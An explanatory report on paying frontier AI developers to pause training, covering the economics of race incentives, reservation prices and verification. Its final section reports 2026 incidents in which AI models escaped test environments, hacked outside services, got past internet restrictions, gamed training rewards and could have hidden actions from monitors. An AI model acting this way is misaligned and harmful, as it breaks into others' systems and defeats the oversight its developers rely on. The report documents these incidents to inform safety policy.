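# Paying AI developers to pause: what a compensated moratorium would cost and whether it would buy safety

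## What a paid pause is and why it is proposed

In a compensated moratorium, or paid pause, a government pays AI developers to stop or slow specified development work for a time. Slowing the work without stopping it is, strictly, a slowdown, or "pacing". The recipients would be frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training builds or improves a model, while inference, which customers pay for, runs a finished one. Both use the same chips and data centres, whose capacity the industry calls compute. A paid pause would usually cut training and let inference continue.

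Governments have long paid farmers to leave land idle and factories to close, but there is no known case of a government paying an AI developer to pause.

### Why slow AI development at all

The argument for slowing is mostly about time. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this in his own name, argues that researchers need time at each stage of development to make the next generation of systems safe, and that without it people could permanently lose control of those systems. *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, adds that delay would allow work on safeguards against misuse and on job losses. Over 1,000 employees of frontier developers had just asked Washington, in an open letter, to support building the technical and governance tools that would make pacing possible. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, Fortune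 (2026) reported. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called for slower improvement of the models themselves, a call that the Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) endorsed.

If the companies' own leaders want to slow down, the usual explanation for why they would need to be paid to do so is competition. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers advancing from an AI that automates programming to one that surpasses human experts in every field. This takes them 18 months when they race and 69 months under a common rule that fixes the same research share of compute for all three. They race because each bears only part of the danger that its speed adds, and each wants the commercial prize for arriving first. The model's inputs describe a scenario, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe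 at full speed, so the 51-month gap illustrates the incentive to race and is not a forecast.

Researchers disagree about how bad the incentive to race is. Basu, in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith doubts that this is the right game. Suppose a country expects a 50 percent chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both hold back. It should race if its rival races, but if the rival holds back, it may well prefer to hold back too. In that game, each side mainly needs assurance that the other will hold back, and money helps only so far as it makes the promise to slow down credible.

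### The forms a payment could take

| Form | Who pays | Who receives the money | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee | A government | Each developer that signs | Specified training, while the fee continues |
| Buyout | A government or private fund | The owners of a project | The whole project, for good |
| Purchase of idle compute | A government | The developer or data-centre owner | All use of the chips under contract |
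| Purchase of inference | A government, as customer | The developer | Training on the chips that now serve users |
| Tax relief | The treasury, in lost revenue | Developers with a tax bill | Work above an agreed pace |
| Rescue money | A government, as lender or shareholder | A developer short of cash | Work that the rescue terms forbid |

A monthly fee lets the government stop buying when it no longer sees the need, but leaves it with nothing after the last payment. A buyout nominally lasts longer, though staff can take their knowledge to a competitor unless the contract covers them too. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) is the nearest public proposal to a buyout. Nationalisation would change who owns the companies but would not by itself stop any training runs.

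Other proposals are closer to buying inference, though none would pay the developers. The AI Futures Project suggests that the US government could order companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers, which would amount to a pause on new capabilities. A milder version would require 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. In Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute similarly suggests that developers pledge at least 75 percent of their compute to serving users. One estimate puts the current share below 40 percent. Under Thayer's plan, the companies would donate this compute. Several have already committed $2.4 billion in compute to the Genesis Mission, a federal research programme. In a paid version, the government would be a bulk customer, so the public would get some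 useful computing for its money, which it would not get by paying for idle chips.

Tax relief does little for a company that makes no taxable profit. Rescue money works only when a developer is in financial trouble, and then the government has the stronger bargaining position.

### How developed the idea is

The idea of paying AI developers to pause is not very developed. *Convincing All Capability Researchers*, a forum post circulating by April 2022, considered a related idea: offering large sums to leading researchers as part of an effort to win them over. The money would have gone to individuals rather than companies, and the post warned that the plan might backfire by drawing more people into the race. Four years later, the AI Futures Project included "Taxing/subsidizing" in a list of ways to encourage or discourage whatever a pacing scheme measures. The entry doesn't specify a price,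 contract or recipient, and the group's worked proposals all rely on rules.

Many plans for slowing AI appeared in the autumn of 2026, but hardly any proposed paying developers to slow down. As of November 2026, no government was known to have offered payment, and no known proposal specified what a developer would have to stop, how much it would receive and how anyone would verify that it had stopped. The arguments for and against payment therefore come mostly from general economics and from the related debate over slowing AI without payment.

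### The case for paying

The basic argument comes from the economist Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), which discusses a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's crops. Suppose one more steer would earn the rancher $2 and destroy $3 worth of grain. If the law holds the rancher liable for the damage, he gives up the steer. If it does not, the farmer can offer him $2.50 to give it up, and both come out ahead. If rights are clear and bargaining costs little, the rancher gives up the steer in either case, and the law determines only who bears the cost.

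The same reasoning applies to a month of AI delay. Let $D$ be what the month is worth to the public and $C$ the developer's reservation price, the smallest payment it would accept to pause. If $C < D$, any payment between the two leaves both sides better off. US law currently gives no public authority a general power to halt frontier training, so the public is in roughly the same position as the farmer when the rancher owes him nothing.

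The easy bargaining that Coase assumed is hard to achieve when several developers are racing. In Gan's model, a racing developer accepts one more month of delay only if the month lowers cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period, by at least 0.083, compared with a total of about 1.39 at full speed. Impatience for profit and disregard for risk to others account for just 0.0075 of that 0.083. Fear of losing the prize accounts for the rest, given Gan's assumption that racing developers put half their compute into research. If this is even roughly right, a developer that pauses alone would demand compensation mainly for its lost place in the race, and a deal that binds every rival at once would remove most of that demand. But a deal that needs every company's signature also gives the last one to sign a reason to hold out for more.

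The more practical attraction of a paid pause is that companies might consent to it. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. A company with such commitments has much less reason to fight a contract that covers them than an order to stop. Payment could also keep careful companies from falling behind their competitors, which is one of the tests for pacing policy in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. A paid pause does worse on another test in the same list, that a measure should cost little if the danger proves unlikely.

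Advocates could also argue that paying developers to pause would be faster than regulating them. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog estimated that an ordinary federal rule takes 12 to 24 months to write, after which a single judge could freeze it. The group itself thinks the federal government could require pacing today with little setup. A large new payment would need money from Congress, so the argument holds only for sums that an agency already has authority to spend.

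A government that pays for a pause could ask to see the companies' records in return. Without them, it cannot tell whether chips are serving customers or training a new model. The AI Futures Project would give auditors the same access as a privileged employee so that they could check this. Six AI and chip companies also accepted safety audits without payment in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. But the accord sets no limit on speed and no penalties, so a paid contract could still add an enforceable right to verify the pace of work.

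### The case against

Some opponents would reject any plan that depends on the companies' agreement. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cautions officials against negotiating with AI companies at all, and predicts that the companies' heads will object loudly to the right plans. This objection rests on a widely held principle that whoever creates a risk should bear its cost. A paid pause would reverse that principle, because taxpayers would compensate companies for not doing something the companies themselves describe as possibly catastrophic. Coase's argument doesn't answer this objection, because it concerns whether the harmful activity stops, not who deserves the money.

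Payment may also reward threats. If the fee rises with the danger or value of the halted project, a developer gains by planning a more dangerous or valuable one. Economists call this moral hazard, which means that people take more risks when someone else bears the cost or pays for the remedy. An AI developer might announce a larger training run shortly before negotiations, and investors might fund new projects in the hope of a buyout.

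The fee also needs a baseline, which is an estimate of what the recipient would have done without payment. If an electricity company pays households for using less power than they did last week, a household that ran every heater last week gets paid just for returning to normal use. A developer can inflate its baseline in the same way by overstating its training plans, which it knows far better than any official does.

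A payment to pause has additionality if it causes a delay that would not have happened without it. Paying a neighbour $50 not to hold a party fails this test if the neighbour never planned one. There are reasons to doubt that paying AI developers would pass. Doctorow (2026), in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, argues that the companies lose money on every new customer, which the industry denies, and that a moratorium would rescue their executives. The Irish Times favours a slowdown but finds it reasonable to suspect that the industry's leaders just want relief from a very expensive race. Developers also paused some work in 2026 without any payment.

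*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate. A disaster would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate risk, they may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. At high risk, self-interest keeps them from racing indefinitely, so a payment might buy restraint they would have shown anyway. But the model includes only the firms' own losses, and a risk too small to slow them could still be intolerable to everyone else. In that case, a payment would have the best chance of buying delay that would not otherwise happen.

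Faster development elsewhere can undo even a real delay in one place. Economists call this leakage, the movement of a halted activity to people, places or methods that the agreement does not cover. In Gan's model, when one developer adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety gain from a common rule. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the US halted. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* describes restraint in the face of foreign rivals as unilateral disarmament. Work can also shift to methods that the pause still allows. During an inference-only pause, companies could stockpile training data for later, and engineers would go on making models cheaper to run.

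Finally, a delay with no leakage at all might still fail to reduce the danger. Gan writes the hazard at any moment as

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}$$

where $F$ is capability, $\dot F$ the speed at which it rises and $S$ the stock of safety knowledge. The term $h(F)$ is the danger of having models of that capability in use, and $k(F)\,\dot F$ the danger of training stronger ones. A pause sets $\dot F$ to zero, so the second danger vanishes while the first continues every month that the existing models run. It shrinks only as safety knowledge grows; in Gan's calibration, a year of safety research at the baseline rate cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36 percent of what it would have been. If models in use posed a constant danger and training added none, slower development would raise the total risk, because people would live with that danger for longer before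 the period ended. There is also the risk of a compute overhang, unused capacity that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump in capability when it ends. The AI Futures Project worries about this most for long international agreements.

Smaller companies also object that a freeze would keep them behind the leaders. David Bellamy, whose institute in the United Arab Emirates builds open-source models about six months behind the leaders, told NPR that whoever has the strongest model on the day of a freeze would dominate the market (WKAR, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, 2026). Paying only the leaders would give them public money as well as a protected lead.

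### The alternatives to payment

A mandate orders developers to stop or slow. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a ten-year halt that researchers proposed in October 2026, which would rely on chips that can run models but not practically train them. A tax can make speed expensive instead of making delay profitable, but Senator Bernie Sanders's plan, which the Cato Institute (2026) describes, is a one-time 50 percent levy in company stock that would give the government votes to block harmful decisions. Liability makes developers pay for the damage they cause, but it deters little if the damage is so large that nobody could collect. Voluntary restraint costs the public nothing, but it can break down when one company defects, and it carries legal risk. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had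 agreed to slow development in violation of antitrust law.

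## What a pause costs a developer

A developer's reservation price is what it expects to earn if it carries on minus what it expects to earn if it pauses. Money it would earn or owe either way cancels out, including some of the largest sums in the public debate. The price is easiest to calculate for Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before listing its shares in November 2026. Suppose Anthropic stops all training for six months and keeps selling its existing models, while its rivals carry on.

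### Adding up the price

Most of Anthropic's income would continue during a pause. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts its unaudited revenue at $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third. Revenue for all of 2025 was only $4.59 billion (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, 2026). At the third-quarter pace, six months of sales come to about $34 billion. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), estimates that in the first half of the year Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. At that rate, Anthropic would still bring in about $22 billion during a six-month pause, which the government would not have to compensate.

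Anthropic would lose growth. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 percent of the company's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. By the end of a six-month pause, every model it sold would be older than that, except any it had finished training beforehand and held back to release during the pause.

In a June 2026 essay that Willison (2026) quotes, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, explained why a model's age matters so much. Training a frontier model is enormously expensive, and the developer earns back much of the cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Ball argued that every week of delay shortens that period. He was objecting to government limits on who could use new models, which come after the developer has paid for the training. A halt to training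 hurts less, because the developer hasn't yet spent the money on the next model. Ball's argument also assumes that rivals keep releasing better models. If they stop too, the current models stay near the front for longer, and developers have more time to earn back what they spent on them.

Suppose that Anthropic's sales would have grown by 20 percent a quarter, but it pauses while its competitors continue, and its sales stay flat for a year. That year covers six months of halted training and six more to finish and release the delayed model. Anthropic loses about $41 billion in sales, of which it would have kept $27 billion. That $27 billion falls to $12 billion if sales would have grown by only 10 percent a quarter, and rises to $67 billion at 40 percent. Sales may also fall during the pause rather than stay flat. Models that anyone can download trail the closed ones by only about four months,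 and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20 percent in September.

The fee depends on how fast the developer would have grown without the pause, which nobody can observe once the pause has begun. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 145 percent in the second quarter and by 47 percent in the third. An official who assumed the second-quarter rate would continue would have expected $28 billion of revenue in the third quarter, $11 billion more than the company took in.

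A developer can offset some of the lost growth with the training money it saves, but it saves less than its research budget suggests. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic used at least $5.9 billion of compute on training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026, about two-thirds of its total compute bill. Much of its capacity comes under contracts that run for years, and it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum sums whether or not it uses their chips. It has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for compute, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) points out that the $518 billion Reuters reported in September came from an earlier draft and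 a different way of counting.

A developer owes the money under these contracts whether it trains or not, so pausing does not increase the debt, though a developer negotiating a fee would surely put the contracts at the top of its bill. They do limit how much a pause can save. The chips don't have to sit idle either. Anthropic's customers want more computing than it can supply, so it could move chips from training to serving paying customers.

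Anthropic could also use those chips to replace its short-term rentals, which cost $5.0 billion in the third quarter and are much more expensive than capacity under long contracts. Replacing all of them would save about $10 billion in six months. Anthropic could also cancel its contract with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, which will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. From the end of March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. If a six-month pause began after that, giving notice on the first day would save about three months' rent, or $9 billion. This may overlap with the saving on short-term rentals, and a developer that gives up scarce chips may struggle to get them back.

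The remaining cost is keeping the staff. Hypothetical bonuses of $2 million each for 1,000 key researchers would total $2 billion.

| Item | Effect on Anthropic's price for pausing alone |
|---|---|
| Sales of existing models | None, because they continue |
| Growth lost over a year | +$27 billion |
| Short-term compute it stops renting | −$10 billion |
| Long-term compute contracts | None, because it pays in either case |
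| Bonuses to keep researchers | +$2 billion |
| Lasting loss of market position (5 percent of share value) | +$65 billion |
| Total | $84 billion |

More than three-quarters of that total is a guess about profits lost after the first year. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), so each percentage point of lasting damage to its value costs $13 billion. The 5 percent figure is an assumption. It covers only the later profits because a share price already reflects the profits that investors expect, and adding the whole fall in the price to the lost growth would count the same loss twice.

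Share prices also move for reasons unrelated to a pause. In early October, prospective investors thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. They cut this to $1.4–1.5 trillion after seeing its finances, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after technology shares fell in November. A contract that reimbursed shareholders for every fall would have cost the government hundreds of billions of dollars for these unrelated losses. Investors may not mark a company down much for a short delay. Before its listing, Anthropic disclosed that it had put off training a new frontier model for more than a month to improve security (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026). Its shares still sold for $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. A six-month pause would test investors' confidence much more, and Anthropic warned them that pauses could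 delay revenue and leave it behind competitors (NDTV, *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*).

Anthropic might accept a payment smaller than its full financial loss. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, so outside shareholders could not easily block a deal. But the founders own about 10 percent of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The blogger thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down on its own (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

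Outsiders know much less about OpenAI. It spent $34 billion in 2025, including $19 billion on research and development, according to audited figures obtained by the Financial Times and summarised in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO* (2026). The only figures for 2026 are unaudited run rates, which scale a recent month or quarter up to a full year. The Paypers gives $50 billion, citing a source who spoke to Reuters in October, while Axios reported nearly $70 billion in September. A fee based on figures this uncertain could be wrong by billions of dollars, so a government would need to see the accounts before making an offer.

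### Why staff paid in shares resist a pause

A pause can cost more than a developer's accounts suggest because its staff own shares. If the share price fell 10 percent during a six-month pause, a researcher with a $400,000 salary and $5 million in shares would keep the salary but lose $500,000, more than a year's pay. Anthropic's listing made thousands of people millionaires on paper. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day, but most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the bulk of theirs, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A pause in that period would reduce the value of shares they could not yet sell.

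A developer that pauses can lose unhappy staff to one that is still training models. The forum post *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that this gives companies a strong reason never to pause. The people who build frontier models tend to have high status, long-standing connections and knowledge that would speed up a rival. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, most of the company's employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, does not enforce most contracts that forbid staff from joining a competitor, so a company there has to give its researchers a reason to stay.

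The post suggests early warning, other projects to work on, or several years of paid leave. One commenter would go further and pay staff mainly in money that keeps its value when development stops, and another would have companies buy back employees' existing shares. A buyback removes the incentive more thoroughly than a bonus, but it is expensive at current share prices. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and if they held an average of $5 million in shares each, buying back half of those shares would cost about $13 billion.

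The problem may be narrower than the post suggests. Another commenter points out that people who keep servers running or clean data can do the same job whatever the company is training, so only a fairly small group of researchers would need new work. The post's author also admits knowing almost nothing about how these companies run internally. The threat to leave is weaker if every major developer pauses at once, because researchers have fewer places to go.

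### When the rival pauses too

Most of the reservation price also depends on what the rival does. An invented example with two developers, A and B, shows how large this effect is. The numbers are profits in billions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B continues | B pauses |
|---|---|---|
| A continues | 10, 10 | 18, 2 |
| A pauses | 2, 18 | 12, 12 |

If both developers continue, each earns 10. If both pause, each earns 12, because they save training money and neither loses customers to the other. If only one pauses, it earns 2, while its rival takes most of the market and earns 18.

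If A expects B to continue, pausing would cut A's profit from 10 to 2, so A would need a payment of more than 8 to pause. If B has already paused, A would earn 12 by pausing too and 18 by continuing, so it would still need more than 6. Without payment or enforcement, each developer does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so they end up with 10 each even though both would prefer the 12 they would earn if both paused.

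An enforceable contract that binds both developers changes this. Each now chooses between 12 if both pause and 10 if neither does, so it should sign without any payment. To get the same result without enforcement, the government would have to pay each developer more than 6, or more than 12 in total, and promise either one more than 8 if the other backed out. The money would only ensure that neither developer gained from cheating, because pausing together is profitable and leaves no cost to cover.

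Enforcement can supply that commitment more cheaply. Suppose each developer deposits 9 and loses it if it trains during the pause. A developer that trains while its rival pauses now earns 18 − 9 = 9, less than the 12 it would earn by pausing. If its rival also trains, it earns 10 − 9 = 1, less than the 2 it would earn by pausing. Both developers therefore pause and get their deposits back, and the public pays only for inspection. The government would probably have to set up the scheme, since competition law can treat a private agreement between rivals to pause as collusion.

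A joint pause may not save money, though. Long-term contracts may leave developers little spending to cut, investors may pull out, or a foreign developer outside the agreement may take the customers. Suppose each developer then earns 7 instead of 12 when both pause.

| What A needs in order to pause | Joint pause earns 12 each | Joint pause earns 7 each |
|---|---|---|
| B continues | More than 8 | More than 8 |
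| B pauses, but nobody enforces the deal | More than 6 | More than 11 |
| An enforced contract binds both | Nothing | More than 3 |

Compensation is now necessary even with perfect enforcement, because a joint pause leaves each developer 3 worse off than racing. Without enforcement, each needs more than 11. If $J$ is what each developer earns in a joint pause, the payment it needs when its rival has paused splits into two parts:

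$$18 - J = (10 - J) + 8$$

The term $10 - J$ is the real cost of pausing, and compensation is due only when it is positive. The 8 is the extra profit from being the only developer still training, and enforcement removes the temptation to seek it, whatever $J$ is. The first question for officials is therefore whether a joint pause would leave developers worse off than the race. The $84 billion figure for Anthropic can't be used to answer this, because it assumes that rivals keep training.

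### A race that includes the danger

The two-developer example leaves out the risk that racing leads to disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) includes it in a model of $n$ teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and $1 - e$ if a rival wins safely. Enmity, $e$, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

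If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all choose the same level of safety:

$$s = \frac{\mu}{ne}$$

with a maximum of 1. Take two bitter enemies, with $e = 1$ and $\mu = 1$. Each chooses a safety level of one-half, so there is a 50 percent chance of disaster. With five such teams the chance is 80 percent, because each has less hope of winning and more reason to cut corners. With two teams and half the enmity, the danger disappears. It also disappears if $\mu$ is 2, because differences in skill then matter more and cutting corners helps less.

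Surprisingly, information makes the race in the model more dangerous. If every team can see every team's capability, the leader chooses $s = \Delta/e$, again up to 1, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the second team. If the leader took more care, the second team would prefer to drop some of its own precautions and overtake it. For the same two enemies, the average lead is one-third, and the average chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent.

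This model doesn't include pauses, but one can treat a pause as a loss of capability relative to the other teams. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and $e$ is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. If the government pays only the leader to pause, and its lead falls to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. If the government instead pays only the second team, and the gap grows to 0.5, the chance falls to zero. Paying only the second team would be a strange policy to defend in public, and it would fail if a third team were close behind. But the example shows that a pause by one company can make everyone less safe if it turns a comfortable lead into a close race.

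A joint pause leaves the lead as it was, so it doesn't change the danger in this model, where safety is only a choice about how much speed to give up. Unlike in Gan's model, the teams never learn anything. The case for a joint pause therefore depends on what researchers would learn during it.

The result about information also matters for how officials would verify a pause. Inspectors need to know whether a company is training, but if competitors learn from them who is ahead and by how much, the race after the pause could become more dangerous. To reduce this risk, inspectors could report violations but keep companies' progress confidential. The model is too simple to predict how much more dangerous the race would become. Real developers make many decisions over several years, they differ in how much they care about safety, and some precautions improve a product instead of slowing it down.

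### What the government should be willing to pay

The most a government should pay depends on what the pause is worth to the public, not on what it costs the developer:

$$P_{\max} = \Delta p \times V - B$$

Here $\Delta p$ is how much the pause lowers the probability of a catastrophe, $V$ is the value of avoiding that catastrophe, and $B$ is the value of the benefits the public loses because better AI arrives later. If the result is negative, the government should pay nothing.

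The economist Charles Jones offers a way to estimate $V$ in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the roughly $10 million that US policymakers commonly use as the value of preventing one death. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. He estimates that during the Covid-19 pandemic the US gave up about 4 percent of its output to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He concludes that spending at least 1 percent of national output each year on reducing AI risk can be worthwhile, even if the lives of future generations are given no value. One percent of the roughly $30 trillion US economy is about $300 billion a year.

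Jones considers spending that reduces risk, and he would recommend less of it if it were less effective. He does not set a price for a pause, and paying a developer to pause reduces risk only if the delay does.

We can still use his value per life to show how much the answer depends on $\Delta p$. For about 340 million Americans, $V$ is $3,400 trillion. If the delayed models would have raised US output by 1 percent, getting them six months late costs $150 billion, which is $B$.

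| Fall in the probability of catastrophe | Value of that fall | Most the government should pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $34 trillion | $33.85 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $3.4 trillion | $3.25 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $340 billion | $190 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $34 billion | Nothing |

The answer drops from $190 billion to nothing between the last two rows. The break-even point is a fall in risk of about 1 in 23,000, which is too small for any experiment or forecast to measure. The top row is no practical guide either, since the sum is more than the country produces in a year. It mainly shows that if a pause removed a whole percentage point of risk, the fee would hardly matter to the decision.

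An official would have to estimate $\Delta p$ from several guesses. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe without a pause, and that six months of extra safety work would remove one-hundredth of that risk. Suppose also that there is a 50 percent chance that the developers would have paused without payment, and that faster work elsewhere would undo half of the gain. Together, these guesses imply that paying for the pause would lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 4,000, which is worth $850 billion. If the safety work removed only one-thousandth of the risk, the reduction would be worth $85 billion, less than the value of the delayed benefits. Two people who agree about the overall danger could therefore disagree about whether to pay, because they expect different results from six months of research.

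The value per life is also open to dispute, because economists estimate it from small risks, such as the extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs, and it may not apply to a disaster that kills everyone. The estimate leaves out people in other countries and people not yet born, and counting them would raise $V$. The delayed benefits could also be much larger than $150 billion, particularly if better AI would have led to new medicines, in which case some of the loss would be in lives.

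The government should aim to pay each developer's reservation price, the lowest payment it would accept to pause, even if the most the government could justify paying is much higher. If developers learned that a pause was worth trillions to the government, each could demand far more than pausing would cost the developer. Each developer knows its own reservation price better than anyone else does, and Germany's auctions for closing coal plants were one attempt to make companies reveal theirs.

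## Pauses that AI developers made without payment

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training without asking for payment. They preferred stopping to continuing, so their reservation price for pausing that work over that period was zero or less. Whether these pauses are useful evidence about a six-month pause depends on what the companies stopped, for how long, and why they started again.

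### The 2023 letter

The best-known earlier call for a pause was an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks. It asked developers for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 50,000 people signed within two months, but no major developer announced a halt.

Most of the early signatories probably never expected a six-month pause. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, emailed 143 of them, and almost none of the 37 who replied had signed with much hope of one. They mostly wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. One of them, Peter Reiner, thought the companies had slowed down, but added that nobody could know whether they would otherwise have gone faster. A government that paid for a pause would face the same uncertainty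 about whether its payment had changed what the companies did.

### What stopped in 2026

The main halts of 2026 affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards the attempts that score well. The model does this in "environments", which contain the tasks and the tools it may use. It often runs code there, so a badly sealed environment can let it reach the internet.

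| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | Its models broke into other companies' systems during a test | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI, September | A model in training got onto the internet | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Work on less capable models | 11 days |
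| Anthropic, April | Faulty training environments | Changes to those environments | Repairs and testing | About a month |
| Anthropic, August | Its models entered real systems during outside tests | Higher-risk training environments and some cybersecurity tests | Lower-risk training | Several weeks, and longer for some environments |

OpenAI's first halt came after its models escaped a test environment in July and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let jobs resume one at a time.

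A second concern arose in early August, when OpenAI concluded that Astra, a forthcoming model that had no part in the July incident, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. The company told the Trump administration that it would delay the release, a White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it put no figure on either. It estimated that monitoring its models uses about 20 percent as much computing as the work being monitored. The two-week halt was over by the time of that post, 18 August, and OpenAI has not published the halt's start and end dates. The largest planned training run restarted on 28 August, according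 to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), while some small experimental runs stayed on hold.

The wider halt in September came after a model in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes. During the halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own enclosures, and they succeeded. In The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says the agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, but found no easy way out that its monitors would have missed. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

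The public heard about the restart three weeks later, on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had reported several weaknesses they found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI alone decided that its systems were safe enough to resume training.

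Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Withholding a model from customers costs the developer revenue but doesn't by itself stop it from training the next one.

Anthropic's August halt began after the company found that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests run by outside partners. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly suspended its own, and closed higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It used the time to build software that blocks escape attempts. By 31 August, both kinds of test and most of the training had resumed, but some environments were still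 waiting for a manual review or better monitoring software. Anthropic planned an independent review of the incidents with METR, but mentioned no outside approval for restarting.

Anthropic had interrupted its work twice before those incidents became public. In February it discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, because staff were producing new ones faster than they could check them. They found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments in use. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Anthropic also had commercial reasons for some of these steps, since a model that learns to cheat on its tasks is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one.

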